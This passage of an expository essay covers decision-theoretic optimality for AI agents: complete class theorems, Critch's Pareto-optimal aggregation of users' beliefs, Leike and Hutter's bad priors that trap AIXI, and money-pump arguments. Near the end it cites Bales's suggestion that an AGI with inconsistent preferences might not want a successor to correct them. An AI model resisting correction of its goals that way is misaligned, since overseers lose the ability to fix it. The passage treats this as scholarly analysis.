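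For an agent, this means being certain of A but still using B to break ties, so the agent would choose P1 over P6. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) reaches a similar result by allowing infinitesimal weights in the prior, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

### Wald's theorem and infinite classes

Statisticians knew this equivalence long before AI researchers used it. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied rules for making decisions from data, such as deciding whether to accept a batch of goods after testing a sample. The "environment" in his theory is the unknown state of the world, and the score is the expected loss, called the risk, so lower is better. Statisticians call a Pareto-optimal rule *admissible*, and a rule that is Bayes-optimal for some prior a *Bayes rule*. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Four*,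 gives Wald's theorem for finite sets of possible states and data, where it links admissible rules to Bayes rules in both directions.

The complete class theorem takes its name from the term for a class of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician therefore loses nothing by considering only the rules in a complete class.

With infinitely many environments, a policy can be Pareto optimal without being Bayes-optimal for any prior. Suppose somebody has picked a whole number $N$, and each possible $N$ is one environment. The agent can refuse to bet, which earns 0, or it can name a number $k$ and bet that $N$ is no larger, which earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Refusing is Pareto optimal because every bet, and every random mix of bets, loses on average when $N$ is large enough. But whatever prior the agent has, there is some $k$ so large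 that $N$ is probably below it, and betting on that $k$ has a higher expected value than refusing.

The separation argument still yields weights of a kind here, but the weight on each particular $N$ is zero, and all the weight lies above any given number. No prior can be like this, because its weights on the individual environments must add up to one.

*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version of the theorem for infinite classes under three conditions:

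- The class is compact, which means roughly that an endless sequence of environments in it always closes in on an environment that is also in it.
- The risk of each rule changes continuously from one environment to its neighbours.
- The set of achievable risks includes its own lower edge.

In the betting game, the environments $N = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ don't converge to any environment in the class. If we add one in which $N$ is infinite, every bet loses there, so refusing is best for an agent that is certain it is in that environment. Every bet in the game is also dominated, since a bet on $k+1$ always dominates a bet on $k$ and there is no largest bet. Wald's own proof needed similar conditions. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), he assumed a compact set of states and a strong form of continuity.

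Even where such a theorem holds, it may guarantee only that a rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, as it does under the broader conditions in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026). In the standard example, a statistician guesses a quantity from a measurement whose error is normally distributed with variance 1, and the loss is the square of the mistake. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance $s^2$, the best guess is the reading multiplied by $s^2/(s^2+1)$, which is half the reading if $s^2 = 1$ and 99% of it if $s^2 = 99$. Guessing the reading itself is also admissible, but it is only a limit of Bayes rules because it corresponds to an infinitely wide prior.

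### People instead of environments

The separation argument also works if the columns of the table represent people, as *Complete Class* points out. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot, and columns A and B show the utility each expects from each policy. P4 is a bad choice because P2 is better for both of them, and so is P5 because both would rather have the robot flip a coin between P2 and P3. Every remaining policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

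The economist John Harsanyi is known for this result in the case where everyone has the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Shared beliefs matter because they allow us to merge the two averages into one:

$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}[U_A] + w_B\,\mathbb{E}[U_B] = \mathbb{E}[\,w_A U_A + w_B U_B\,]$$

The right-hand side describes an agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function. So if Alice and Bob agree about the facts, a Pareto-optimal robot behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is a fixed compromise between theirs.

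A weight on an environment is a degree of belief, which evidence can show to be wrong, whereas a weight on a person expresses how much that person counts and also depends on the units in which we measure their utility. If we double all of Alice's utilities and halve her weight, the robot behaves the same way. There is also only one true environment, so if A is true, P1's poor result in B never happens. But Alice and Bob both exist, so if the robot follows P1, Bob does get a utility of 1.

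Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require the weights to be fair. *Complete Class* compares this with a single agent, which needs some prior but has further reasons to prefer one that doesn't rule too much out. Similarly, a group needs some weights, and people who care about equality have to argue separately for equal ones. They would also have to deal with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which Russell lists in *Provably Beneficial AI* as a further problem for a robot that serves many people. A utility monster gets so much more utility out of everything than other people do that maximising a weighted sum would mean giving them nearly all of it.

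We also cannot always find weights that are positive for everyone. If the set of achievable utilities has a curved edge, some Pareto-optimal compromises maximise the weighted sum only when somebody's weight is zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem for groups whose choices fit a weighted sum only approximately.

### When people disagree about the facts

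Alice and Bob may have different beliefs as well as different goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what Pareto optimality requires of their robot in that case. His examples are couples who share a household robot and countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI together or race to build their own.

In his example, the robot is about to see a cake and has to divide it. Each person gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects

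$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$$

So both prefer the second policy. But a robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities won't follow it. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, gives everything to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two of these options, but Critch checks that no way of breaking the ties gives both people 27.

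Critch's solution is to let the weights change. Write $P_j(o_{<t} \mid a_{<t})$ for the probability that person $j$'s beliefs gave to the robot's observations so far, given the actions it took. In every cycle, a Pareto-optimal robot picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_j \; w_j \, P_j(o_{<t} \mid a_{<t}) \; \mathbb{E}_j[\,U_j \mid h_{<t}, a\,]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_j$ uses person $j$'s own beliefs, so the robot judges how good an action is for Alice by what Alice thinks will happen. The factor in front of the expectation is her current priority, which starts at $w_j$ and shrinks whenever the robot observes something she considered unlikely. Critch calls the result a recursion because one works it out backwards from the last action, taking the robot's later choices as settled.

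Suppose the initial weights are equal, and the robot observes something that Alice gave a probability of 0.8 and Bob gave 0.2. Their priorities are now $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, a ratio of 4 to 1. After a second observation like this the ratio is 16 to 1, and after ten it is over a million to one. If Bob had given the observation a probability of zero, he would have permanently lost all influence.

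The same rule solves the cake problem. With equal initial weights, seeing red raises Alice's share of the priority to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If she had been only 60% sure of red, and Bob 60% sure of green, her share would have risen only to 0.6, and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would want this, because half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a 60% chance of a whole cake is worth 18.

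This calculation is Bayes' rule, and Critch's proof shows why. He imagines a coin that comes up "Alice" with probability $w_A$ and "Bob" with probability $w_B$. Whichever name comes up, the world works as that person believes, and the robot should pursue that person's utility function. A policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if it is the best policy for this imagined world, where the robot never sees the coin but can learn about it from its observations. This is the same problem as before, with a class of two environments that differ in both how they behave and what they reward. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the observations give no information about the coin, so the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

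Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for *both* people, and zero weights cause no problems under this weaker definition. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the stricter definition but still allows zero weights. Its theorem therefore implies that a robot that cares only about Alice is Pareto optimal even if it destroys something that only Bob wanted. Requiring positive weights fixes this, and they always exist because the robot acts for a fixed number of steps.

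### Should good predictions earn influence?

Critch admits that his result is "a little counterintuitive". It makes sense for the robot to give Alice's forecasts more weight after she has been right, but that doesn't explain why it should also give more weight to what she wants. Being good at predicting a robot's camera images doesn't make somebody's welfare more important.

He answers that this follows from Pareto optimality rather than being an assumption, and that the people themselves would ask for it. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, she will gladly trade some priority in a world without Horsemen for more in a world with them, and he will gladly do the reverse. The robot's policy isn't Pareto optimal if it could still settle another bet that both of them want. If they refuse to let the priorities shift, each gets a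 policy that they consider worse than one they could have had.

Critch also offers a stranger interpretation, in which the imaginary coin stands for a moral fact that the robot discovers by looking at the world. He notes that philosophers usually think this confuses "is" with "ought", but suggests that a person who acts on a compromise between several outlooks might experience the shift in priorities as finding the answer to a moral question.

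The answer in terms of bets is correct but incomplete, and the cake example shows how strange the improvement is. When the robot settles the bet, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas cutting the cake in half would have given them 40 in total. The bet is good for Alice only if the true probability of red is above 2/3, and good for Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single probability makes it good for both. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about that probability. Somebody who thinks a robot should make people better off in fact, and not just by their own expectations, can therefore reasonably reject this kind of Pareto improvement.

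*Complete Class* compares Critch's rule with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to "vote on values, but bet beliefs". Under futarchy, people who lose their bets lose money but keep their vote, whereas under Critch's rule people bet their votes, which the essay calls "rather harsh". It replies that people who don't want to risk everything wouldn't bet everything, and that people who care about the losers would want the robot to look after them. Both replies rely on the utility functions already including this caution and concern. If they don't, the loser can end up with nothing.

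The result also depends on the strong assumption that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and still do not want to change their own. In real life, if Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she should wonder what he has seen. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her priority for his information, but leaves the terms of such a trade for future work.

Somebody also has to choose the initial weights. "Do whatever Alice wants" is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, but Bob would not agree to it. Each person has an outside option, meaning what they could get without the deal, and choosing weights may not be enough to ensure that each gets at least that much. In the table, Alice's utility is in the first column and Bob's is in the second. Suppose Bob could get 4 on his own. If Alice's weight is 5/8, then P1, P2 and every mixture of them have the same weighted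 sum, but Bob will accept only mixtures that give P2 a probability of at least 0.6. Critch proposes changing the utility functions very slightly to curve the edge of the achievable set, so that each choice of weights picks out a single point.

Finally, people may lie about their beliefs. Critch mentions this problem without an example, but the cake can illustrate it. Suppose the weights start equal and Bob is honest, but Alice is 90% sure of red and claims to be only 50% sure. If the cake looks red, her share of the priority is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, and she gets all of it. If it looks green, her share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, just enough for half. By her real beliefs, she now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from a robot that ignored the colour and cut the cake in half.

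## What the criteria exclude when every computable environment is possible

A criterion is useful only if some policies fail it. In the table of five policies, which covered two environments, Pareto optimality excluded P4, and Bayes-optimality with equal weights excluded every policy except P2. An agent that might be in any computable environment has infinitely many possible environments, and the more environments there are, the harder it is for one policy to dominate another.

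### Hutter's theorems about AIXI

Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy such as AIXI's is both Pareto optimal and balanced Pareto optimal. These results seemed strong in 2002 because they required only that the class of environments contain the true one. Reinforcement learning algorithms for unknown environments at the time mostly dealt with a small number of states or some other narrow class. Pareto optimality also holds from any point in the agent's life onwards, in that no other way of continuing dominates AIXI's.

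Hutter considered Pareto optimality necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal, and balanced Pareto optimality a stricter condition.

The first theorem doesn't establish how many other policies are also Pareto optimal. The second amounts to the statement that AIXI has the highest weighted average, which is true by definition, and unreasonable weights make the balance unreasonable too.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

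The coin game shows how a bad policy can become Pareto optimal. As before, the coins are either fair or loaded towards heads. "Always guess zero" has a value of 0.25 with fair coins and 0.01 with loaded ones. "Always guess two" has values of 0.25 and 0.81, so it dominates "always guess zero". If we add an environment where both coins always land tails, "always guess zero" has a value of 1 there and "always guess two" has a value of 0, so neither dominates the other.

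A better challenger guesses zero until it sees a head, and guesses two from then on. It does as well as "always guess zero" with fair coins and with coins that always land tails, and better with loaded coins. To stop it from Pareto-dominating "always guess zero", we need a fourth environment, where the first toss shows two heads and every later toss shows two tails. There the challenger loses the first toss by guessing zero and every later toss by guessing two, while "always guess zero" wins every toss after the first.

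*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any challenger $\tilde\pi$ that would otherwise dominate it, the class of all computable environments contains one in which $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$.

1. The challenger earns more than $\pi$ in at least one environment, so the two must act differently after some history that both could produce. Let $h'$ be the shortest such history, and let $k$ be the cycle in which they first act differently.
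2. Build an environment $\mu$ that repeats the observations and rewards of $h'$ for the first $k-1$ cycles. Both policies earn the same during this time.
3. In cycle $k$, let $\mu$ check the agent's action. If it is the action that $\pi$ takes, $\mu$ gives a reward of 1 in that cycle and in every later one. After any other action, $\mu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever.

With the usual discounting, the difference between the two policies in this environment is

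$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} = \gamma^{\,k-1} > 0$$

The challenger therefore does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$ and doesn't dominate $\pi$. The difference may be tiny, but any difference above zero counts under the definition of Pareto optimality. For example, it is slightly less than 0.01 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policies first differ in cycle 45. A similar construction works for policies that randomise, where $\mu$ rewards an action that $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than the challenger does.

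Each challenger has its own $\mu$. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because together they prevent any challenger from Pareto dominating $\pi$. Each $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

We can do the same to the table of five policies by adding an environment C that pays only P4:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C |
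|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| P2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| P3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| P4 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| P5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

P2 is still better than P4 in A and B, but it no longer dominates P4. No mixture of policies dominates P4 either, because any mixture that sometimes picks another policy earns less than 10 in C. A mixture of P2 and P3 dominated P5, but adding a fourth environment that rewards only P5 would be enough to stop that.

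Leaving strange environments out of the class does not avoid the problem, because $\mu$ is very simple. It needs a counter that runs up to $k$ and two final states, one that gives a reward of 1 forever and one that gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter point out that $\mu$ belongs to the much smaller, well-studied class of environments with finitely many hidden states, so every policy is Pareto optimal in that class too.

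Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal in these classes, including a robot that never moves and one that throws away the medicine it should deliver. For this reason, Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists Pareto optimality among the criteria that are "too weak to be useful". *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the theory to quantum computing, still lists it among the properties of the original agent. That is correct, but this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

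### Program length depends on the machine

Bayes-optimality is harder to satisfy. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, P4 has the highest average only when C has a weight of at least about 13%. Someone who finds C absurd can give it a weight of one in a million, and P2 is then still the best policy by a wide margin.

AIXI's weights come from program lengths, which depend on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a **universal machine**, an idealised computer that can run any program when given a suitable input. Switching to a machine on which an environment's shortest program is ten bits longer therefore cuts that environment's weight about a thousandfold.

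The choice of universal machine matters less for pure prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other when given a compiler of fixed length, so switching machines changes all program lengths by at most a constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a bound for a predictor with a prior that favours shorter programs. The predictor's total error, in bits, exceeds that of any rival program by at most the length of that program on the chosen machine. A bad machine can make this bound arbitrarily large, but it is always finite. The predictor also sees what comes next whether or not it predicted correctly, so it keeps getting the evidence it needs to improve.

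An agent, by contrast, learns only what happens after the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of machine. They start with any universal prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment a positive weight, then shrink all its weights by the same factor and give most of the freed weight to one environment of their choice. The new prior is still universal because every weight remains positive. It corresponds to a language in which the favoured environment has a very short description.

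### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ cycles. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. They design a machine that reads a key of $m$ bits before it reads the program for an environment. In each cycle, if the corresponding bit of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment.

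When $m = 2$, the four keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally long, so they have equal weight. If the agent takes action 0 and then action 1, the keys turn this into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it takes action 1 twice, they turn this into 11, 10, 01 and 00. Both lists contain the same four sequences in a different order, so the average over the keys is the same whatever the agent does.

Every policy then has exactly the same expected value, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. What AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

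Leike and Hutter accept that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the agent's lifetime. It can make AIXI follow almost any given policy.

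Let $\pi$ be a computable policy, such as "stay in the charging dock", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, which is the average of all computable environments under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter define a new environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. They then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and combine the two:

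$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The two weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. If we rescale them to add up to one, $\nu$ has a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has a weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 10/11 and 1/11. Write $v$ for the value that $\xi$ predicts for following $\pi$ from now on. The agent's options then look like this:

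| Next action | Value in $\nu$ (weight 10/11) | Value in $\xi$ (weight 1/11) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow $\pi$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Do anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

So the agent follows $\pi$ whenever $v$ is above 0.1. Suppose a robot with this prior earns 0.2 per cycle by staying in the dock and would earn 0.9 by going out to clean. Once it has learned to expect 0.2 from staying, it never leaves, because it considers leaving worth at most 0.091.

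Experience doesn't correct the mistake while the robot stays in the dock. $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it observes there, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. After a million cycles the robot is still ten times as confident in $\nu$ as in $\xi$, even if nothing bad would happen to it outside.

A supervisor might get the robot to move by giving it almost no reward for staying, since the prior guarantees that it stays only while $v$ is above $\varepsilon$. But the prior's designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the robot stays put as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

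The same construction shows that, for every computable policy and every margin, there is a universal prior that brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Because of discounting, the rewards after some number of cycles carry less total weight than the margin. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a margin of 1%, that number is 459. Only finitely many histories are this long or shorter, and the prescribed policy has positive value after each of them. If $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest of these values, AIXI copies the policy exactly for 459 cycles, and its later actions change its value by less than the margin.

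A proof that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior therefore excludes almost nothing. A proof for a particular prior excludes a great deal, but its worth depends on how good that prior is, and giving positive weight to every computable environment is not enough to make a prior good.

### Right on a third of the bits

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a simple prediction task. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The prescribed policy is right on every third bit, so its average reward is 1/3. Because this is far above $\varepsilon$, AIXI keeps following the policy. Guessing by coin flip is right half the time, so it earns a higher average reward than the supposedly optimal AIXI.

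AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximises only the next reward. This seems to be because it learns the sequence by observation and eventually predicts with near certainty that the next prescribed guess is wrong. Following the policy would then earn almost no expected reward in the next cycle, so the agent loses almost nothing by guessing differently. A more patient agent predicts the error equally well, but it keeps following the policy because deviating could forfeit the rewards for later correct guesses.

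In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, a dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI on one machine for ever if that machine pays something. Such a prior can likewise trap AIXI in any loop of states with some reward.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure it with the same average that AIXI maximises:

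$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

When values lie between 0 and 1, so does the score. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only if the test uses the same weights as AIXI.

If the agent's weights differ from those used in the test, maximising expected value doesn't guarantee a good score. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original test, because the prior can make it follow a computable policy that performs very badly there.

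One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the weights used to score it so that it does badly. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell (a reward of 0 for ever) and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Then AIXI and any agent that starts with the same action score at most 0.001, and all other agents score at least 0.999, so no agent scores in between. Under a third choice of weights, an agent that always does nothing scores within any chosen margin of the top score.

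A Legg-Hutter score therefore has no meaning until somebody states the universal machine. Unlike a change of units, a change of machine can alter which of two agents scores higher.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) keep the latter claim in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calling AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Genewein and colleagues likewise present AIXI's optimality as the basis of the Legg-Hutter score. Both descriptions are defensible if one has already chosen a reasonable universal Turing machine.

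### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose these machines unless they wanted AIXI to fail. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but it is surprisingly hard to define what makes a machine natural.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. A universal computer that receives random bits will sometimes read a compiler by chance and start to behave like another computer, which may later turn into a third, and so on. If each computer accounted for a stable share of the time in the long run, these shares would be natural weights that don't depend on any particular machine. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists on the set of all computers. He also suggests that the reason for this would prevent any other method from completely removing the dependence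 on the choice of machine, although restricting the set of computers can remove some of it.

Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short compilers. Leike and Hutter calculated the compiler lengths for both of their bad machines. The indifference machine needs up to $m$ extra bits to run programs for the standard machine, so the test would exclude it for a long-lived agent. The dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 4 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on how complicated the prescribed policy is, and "do nothing" is very simple. A dogmatic machine can therefore be quite close to the standard one by this measure. The test also requires choosing a standard machine, which is the original problem.

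Averaging over all universal machines does not exclude the bad priors either. Young studied this for prediction by putting a second prior on the machines themselves. He proved that the resulting averages are exactly the priors of single universal machines, so they include all the bad ones. He concludes that if there is a class of natural machines, it cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights.

None of this shows that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic AIXI. An ordinary language has short programs both for environments that punish leaving the dock and for environments that punish staying, and their effects may roughly cancel out. That would be a reasonable guess, but a guess about how the weights balance is much weaker than the original hope that any universal prior would work.

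### Overriding the agent for a while

The prior might matter less if the agent began with a learning phase, during which an operator overrides its choices and makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. This can work immediately against the dogmatic prior. If the operator drives the robot out of the dock and the robot receives a reward above zero, $\nu$ loses all its weight because it assigned that observation probability zero.

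The difficulty is knowing how long the phase should last. Suppose we change $\nu$ so that it punishes disobedience only after the first 10,000 cycles. It then predicts a 10,000-cycle learning phase as well as $\xi$ does, whatever the operator tries, so its weight is unchanged at the end. For any prior, a long enough phase would remove most of the weight on such delayed punishments. But an operator who doesn't know what is wrong with the prior can't tell how long that is.

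The operator must also avoid truly disastrous actions, so the agent's beliefs about them will go untested. This may be harmless if the agent overestimates the danger. But if its prior puts a large weight on an environment that gives an enormous reward for some disastrous action, the learning phase will end without correcting that belief, and the agent can then act on it.

Agents that explore by themselves face a similar choice between leaving some beliefs untested and trying dangerous actions. This includes agents that use Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour.

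### Narrower environment classes

Both criteria exclude more when the class is smaller. With only fair and loaded coins, Pareto optimality does rule out "always guess zero".

The dependence on the prior can also fade with time. Hutter considered ergodic Markov decision processes, which are environments where what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action, and where some policy would visit every state again and again. In any countable class of these environments, a Bayes-optimal agent's value converges to the best possible one, whatever positive weights it started with. The dogmatic prior has no lasting effect here because an agent can always get out of a bad state.

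The result requires an unusual kind of discounting in which the agent plans further ahead as it gets older. For example, if a reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, the next cycle counts for 83% as much as the current one in cycle 10, and 99.8% as much in cycle 1,000. The usual discounting with a fixed $\gamma$ doesn't meet this condition, because the agent never becomes patient enough for long experiments to be worth the reward it gives up during them.

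Hutter's more general theorem covers any class in which some policy eventually does as well as possible in every environment. The class of all computable environments has no such policy. In one of its environments, going left leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to hell. In another, the outcomes are swapped, so whichever way a policy goes first, it fails permanently in one of the two.

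Catt omits this condition in an introductory chapter adapted from the then forthcoming textbook, writing that AIXI will eventually act as well as the optimal agent for its environment, if there is one. Each environment in the class has an optimal policy, so this would mean that AIXI always learns to act optimally. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, and *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* had already shown in 2010 that AIXI can fail to do so.

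A robot that can break, run out of power or injure someone is not in an ergodic environment. Its designers could prove much more about it by assuming an ergodic environment, but the proof would not cover the situations where a guarantee matters most.

### What AIXI still learns

One positive result holds for every universal prior. As AIXI acts, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one, which Leike and Hutter call on-policy convergence. The robot in the dock will correctly learn that staying there earns 0.2 per cycle.

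The robot's mistake concerns only what would happen if it left, and on-policy convergence doesn't cover that. Somebody who compared the robot's predictions with its actual rewards would see only that the predictions were becoming more accurate. To discover the false belief, they would have to find out what the robot expects from actions it never takes, and then find a safe way to test those expectations.

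## Whether a rational agent must maximise expected value

Maximising expected value does not guarantee sensible behaviour, because a bad prior can keep a Bayes-optimal robot in its dock forever. The usual argument for maximising expected value anyway is that an agent that does anything else can be exploited. Someone could offer it a series of trades, each of which it wants to make, that together are certain to leave it worse off.

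### The four axioms

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the theorem's four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
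- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same probabilities.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it gave every outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$, called its utility, and chose the prospect $X$ with the highest average:

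$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o)$$

This theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives the utilities, whereas the separating-line argument derived the weights from each policy's value in each environment.

### A money pump with numbers

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is considering three jobs: a full professorship at \$5,000 (A), an associate professorship at \$5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at \$6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the \$500 difference in salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean has offered her A. He charges her \$20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again after paying \$60, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

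This works only if she considers one trade at a time. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that after buying B she would pay to get A back. Buying B would therefore leave her with A and \$60 less, and she would rather stop at C. She then pays \$20 once for a job she prefers to A, so she avoids a sure loss.

Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" works even on people with foresight. Moved to the dean's office, it consists of three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

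1. Pay \$20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

She would accept the third offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B, so she would accept the second offer too. Refusing the first then means getting B, and she would rather have A and be \$20 poorer. So she accepts the first offer and pays \$20 for a job she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three. Gustafsson describes a longer version that costs her more than a million dollars.

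The argument makes several assumptions:

- She knows every offer in advance, and the dean knows nothing that she doesn't. Losing money to somebody better informed is no sign of irrationality.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and each is strong enough that she would pay something to satisfy it.
- At each step she considers only what she can still get, and ignores earlier plans and refusals.
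- She doesn't treat "A minus \$20, when I could have had A" as a separate, worse outcome than "A minus \$20".
- She trusts herself to choose rationally at any later step that she can reach without making an irrational choice.

Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight worked only if the agent kept trusting in her future rationality even after choosing irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) consider this implausible.

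An agent can avoid exploitation by rejecting the third assumption. If it decides at the start to refuse every offer and sticks to that plan, it keeps A and pays nothing. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such a "resolute" agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. This argument matters less for a machine, because its designers could build it to carry out whatever policy it chose at the start.

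Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for independence and completeness, but not for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble on A that carries a risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C or a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but the penny removes a risk of C, so the agent doesn't face a sure loss.

### Whether advanced AI would satisfy the axioms

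Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Bales asks whether the argument can be used to predict how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least roughly as capable as people, will behave. The prediction is that developers, competition and AI-assisted research will all make systems more competent, and that competent systems won't be exploitable. Bales rejects this prediction, partly because of the argument's gap over continuity and partly because the drawbacks of full consistency may outweigh its benefits.

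Consistent preferences protect an agent from money pumps, but this benefit is smaller than it looks. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the relevant goods. If the inconsistent preferences are about a rare mineral, the exploiter needs the mineral. Consistent preferences also don't protect the agent from lies, threats or someone else's better knowledge of the stock market, which is how people usually take advantage of one another. An agent can lose out without an exploiter if it happens to face the wrong choices in the wrong order, but Bales thinks this justifies only limited consistency.

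Effort spent on making an agent consistent could have gone into something else, such as teaching it about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when the agent's description of the world is detailed enough. And an AGI with inconsistent preferences may not want to correct them in a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to drop or reverse one of these. A successor that prefers A to C would pay to replace C with A, and the original AGI, which prefers C to A, would consider that worse than a waste of money.

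Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards still survive in competitive markets. He admits that this comparison is loose.

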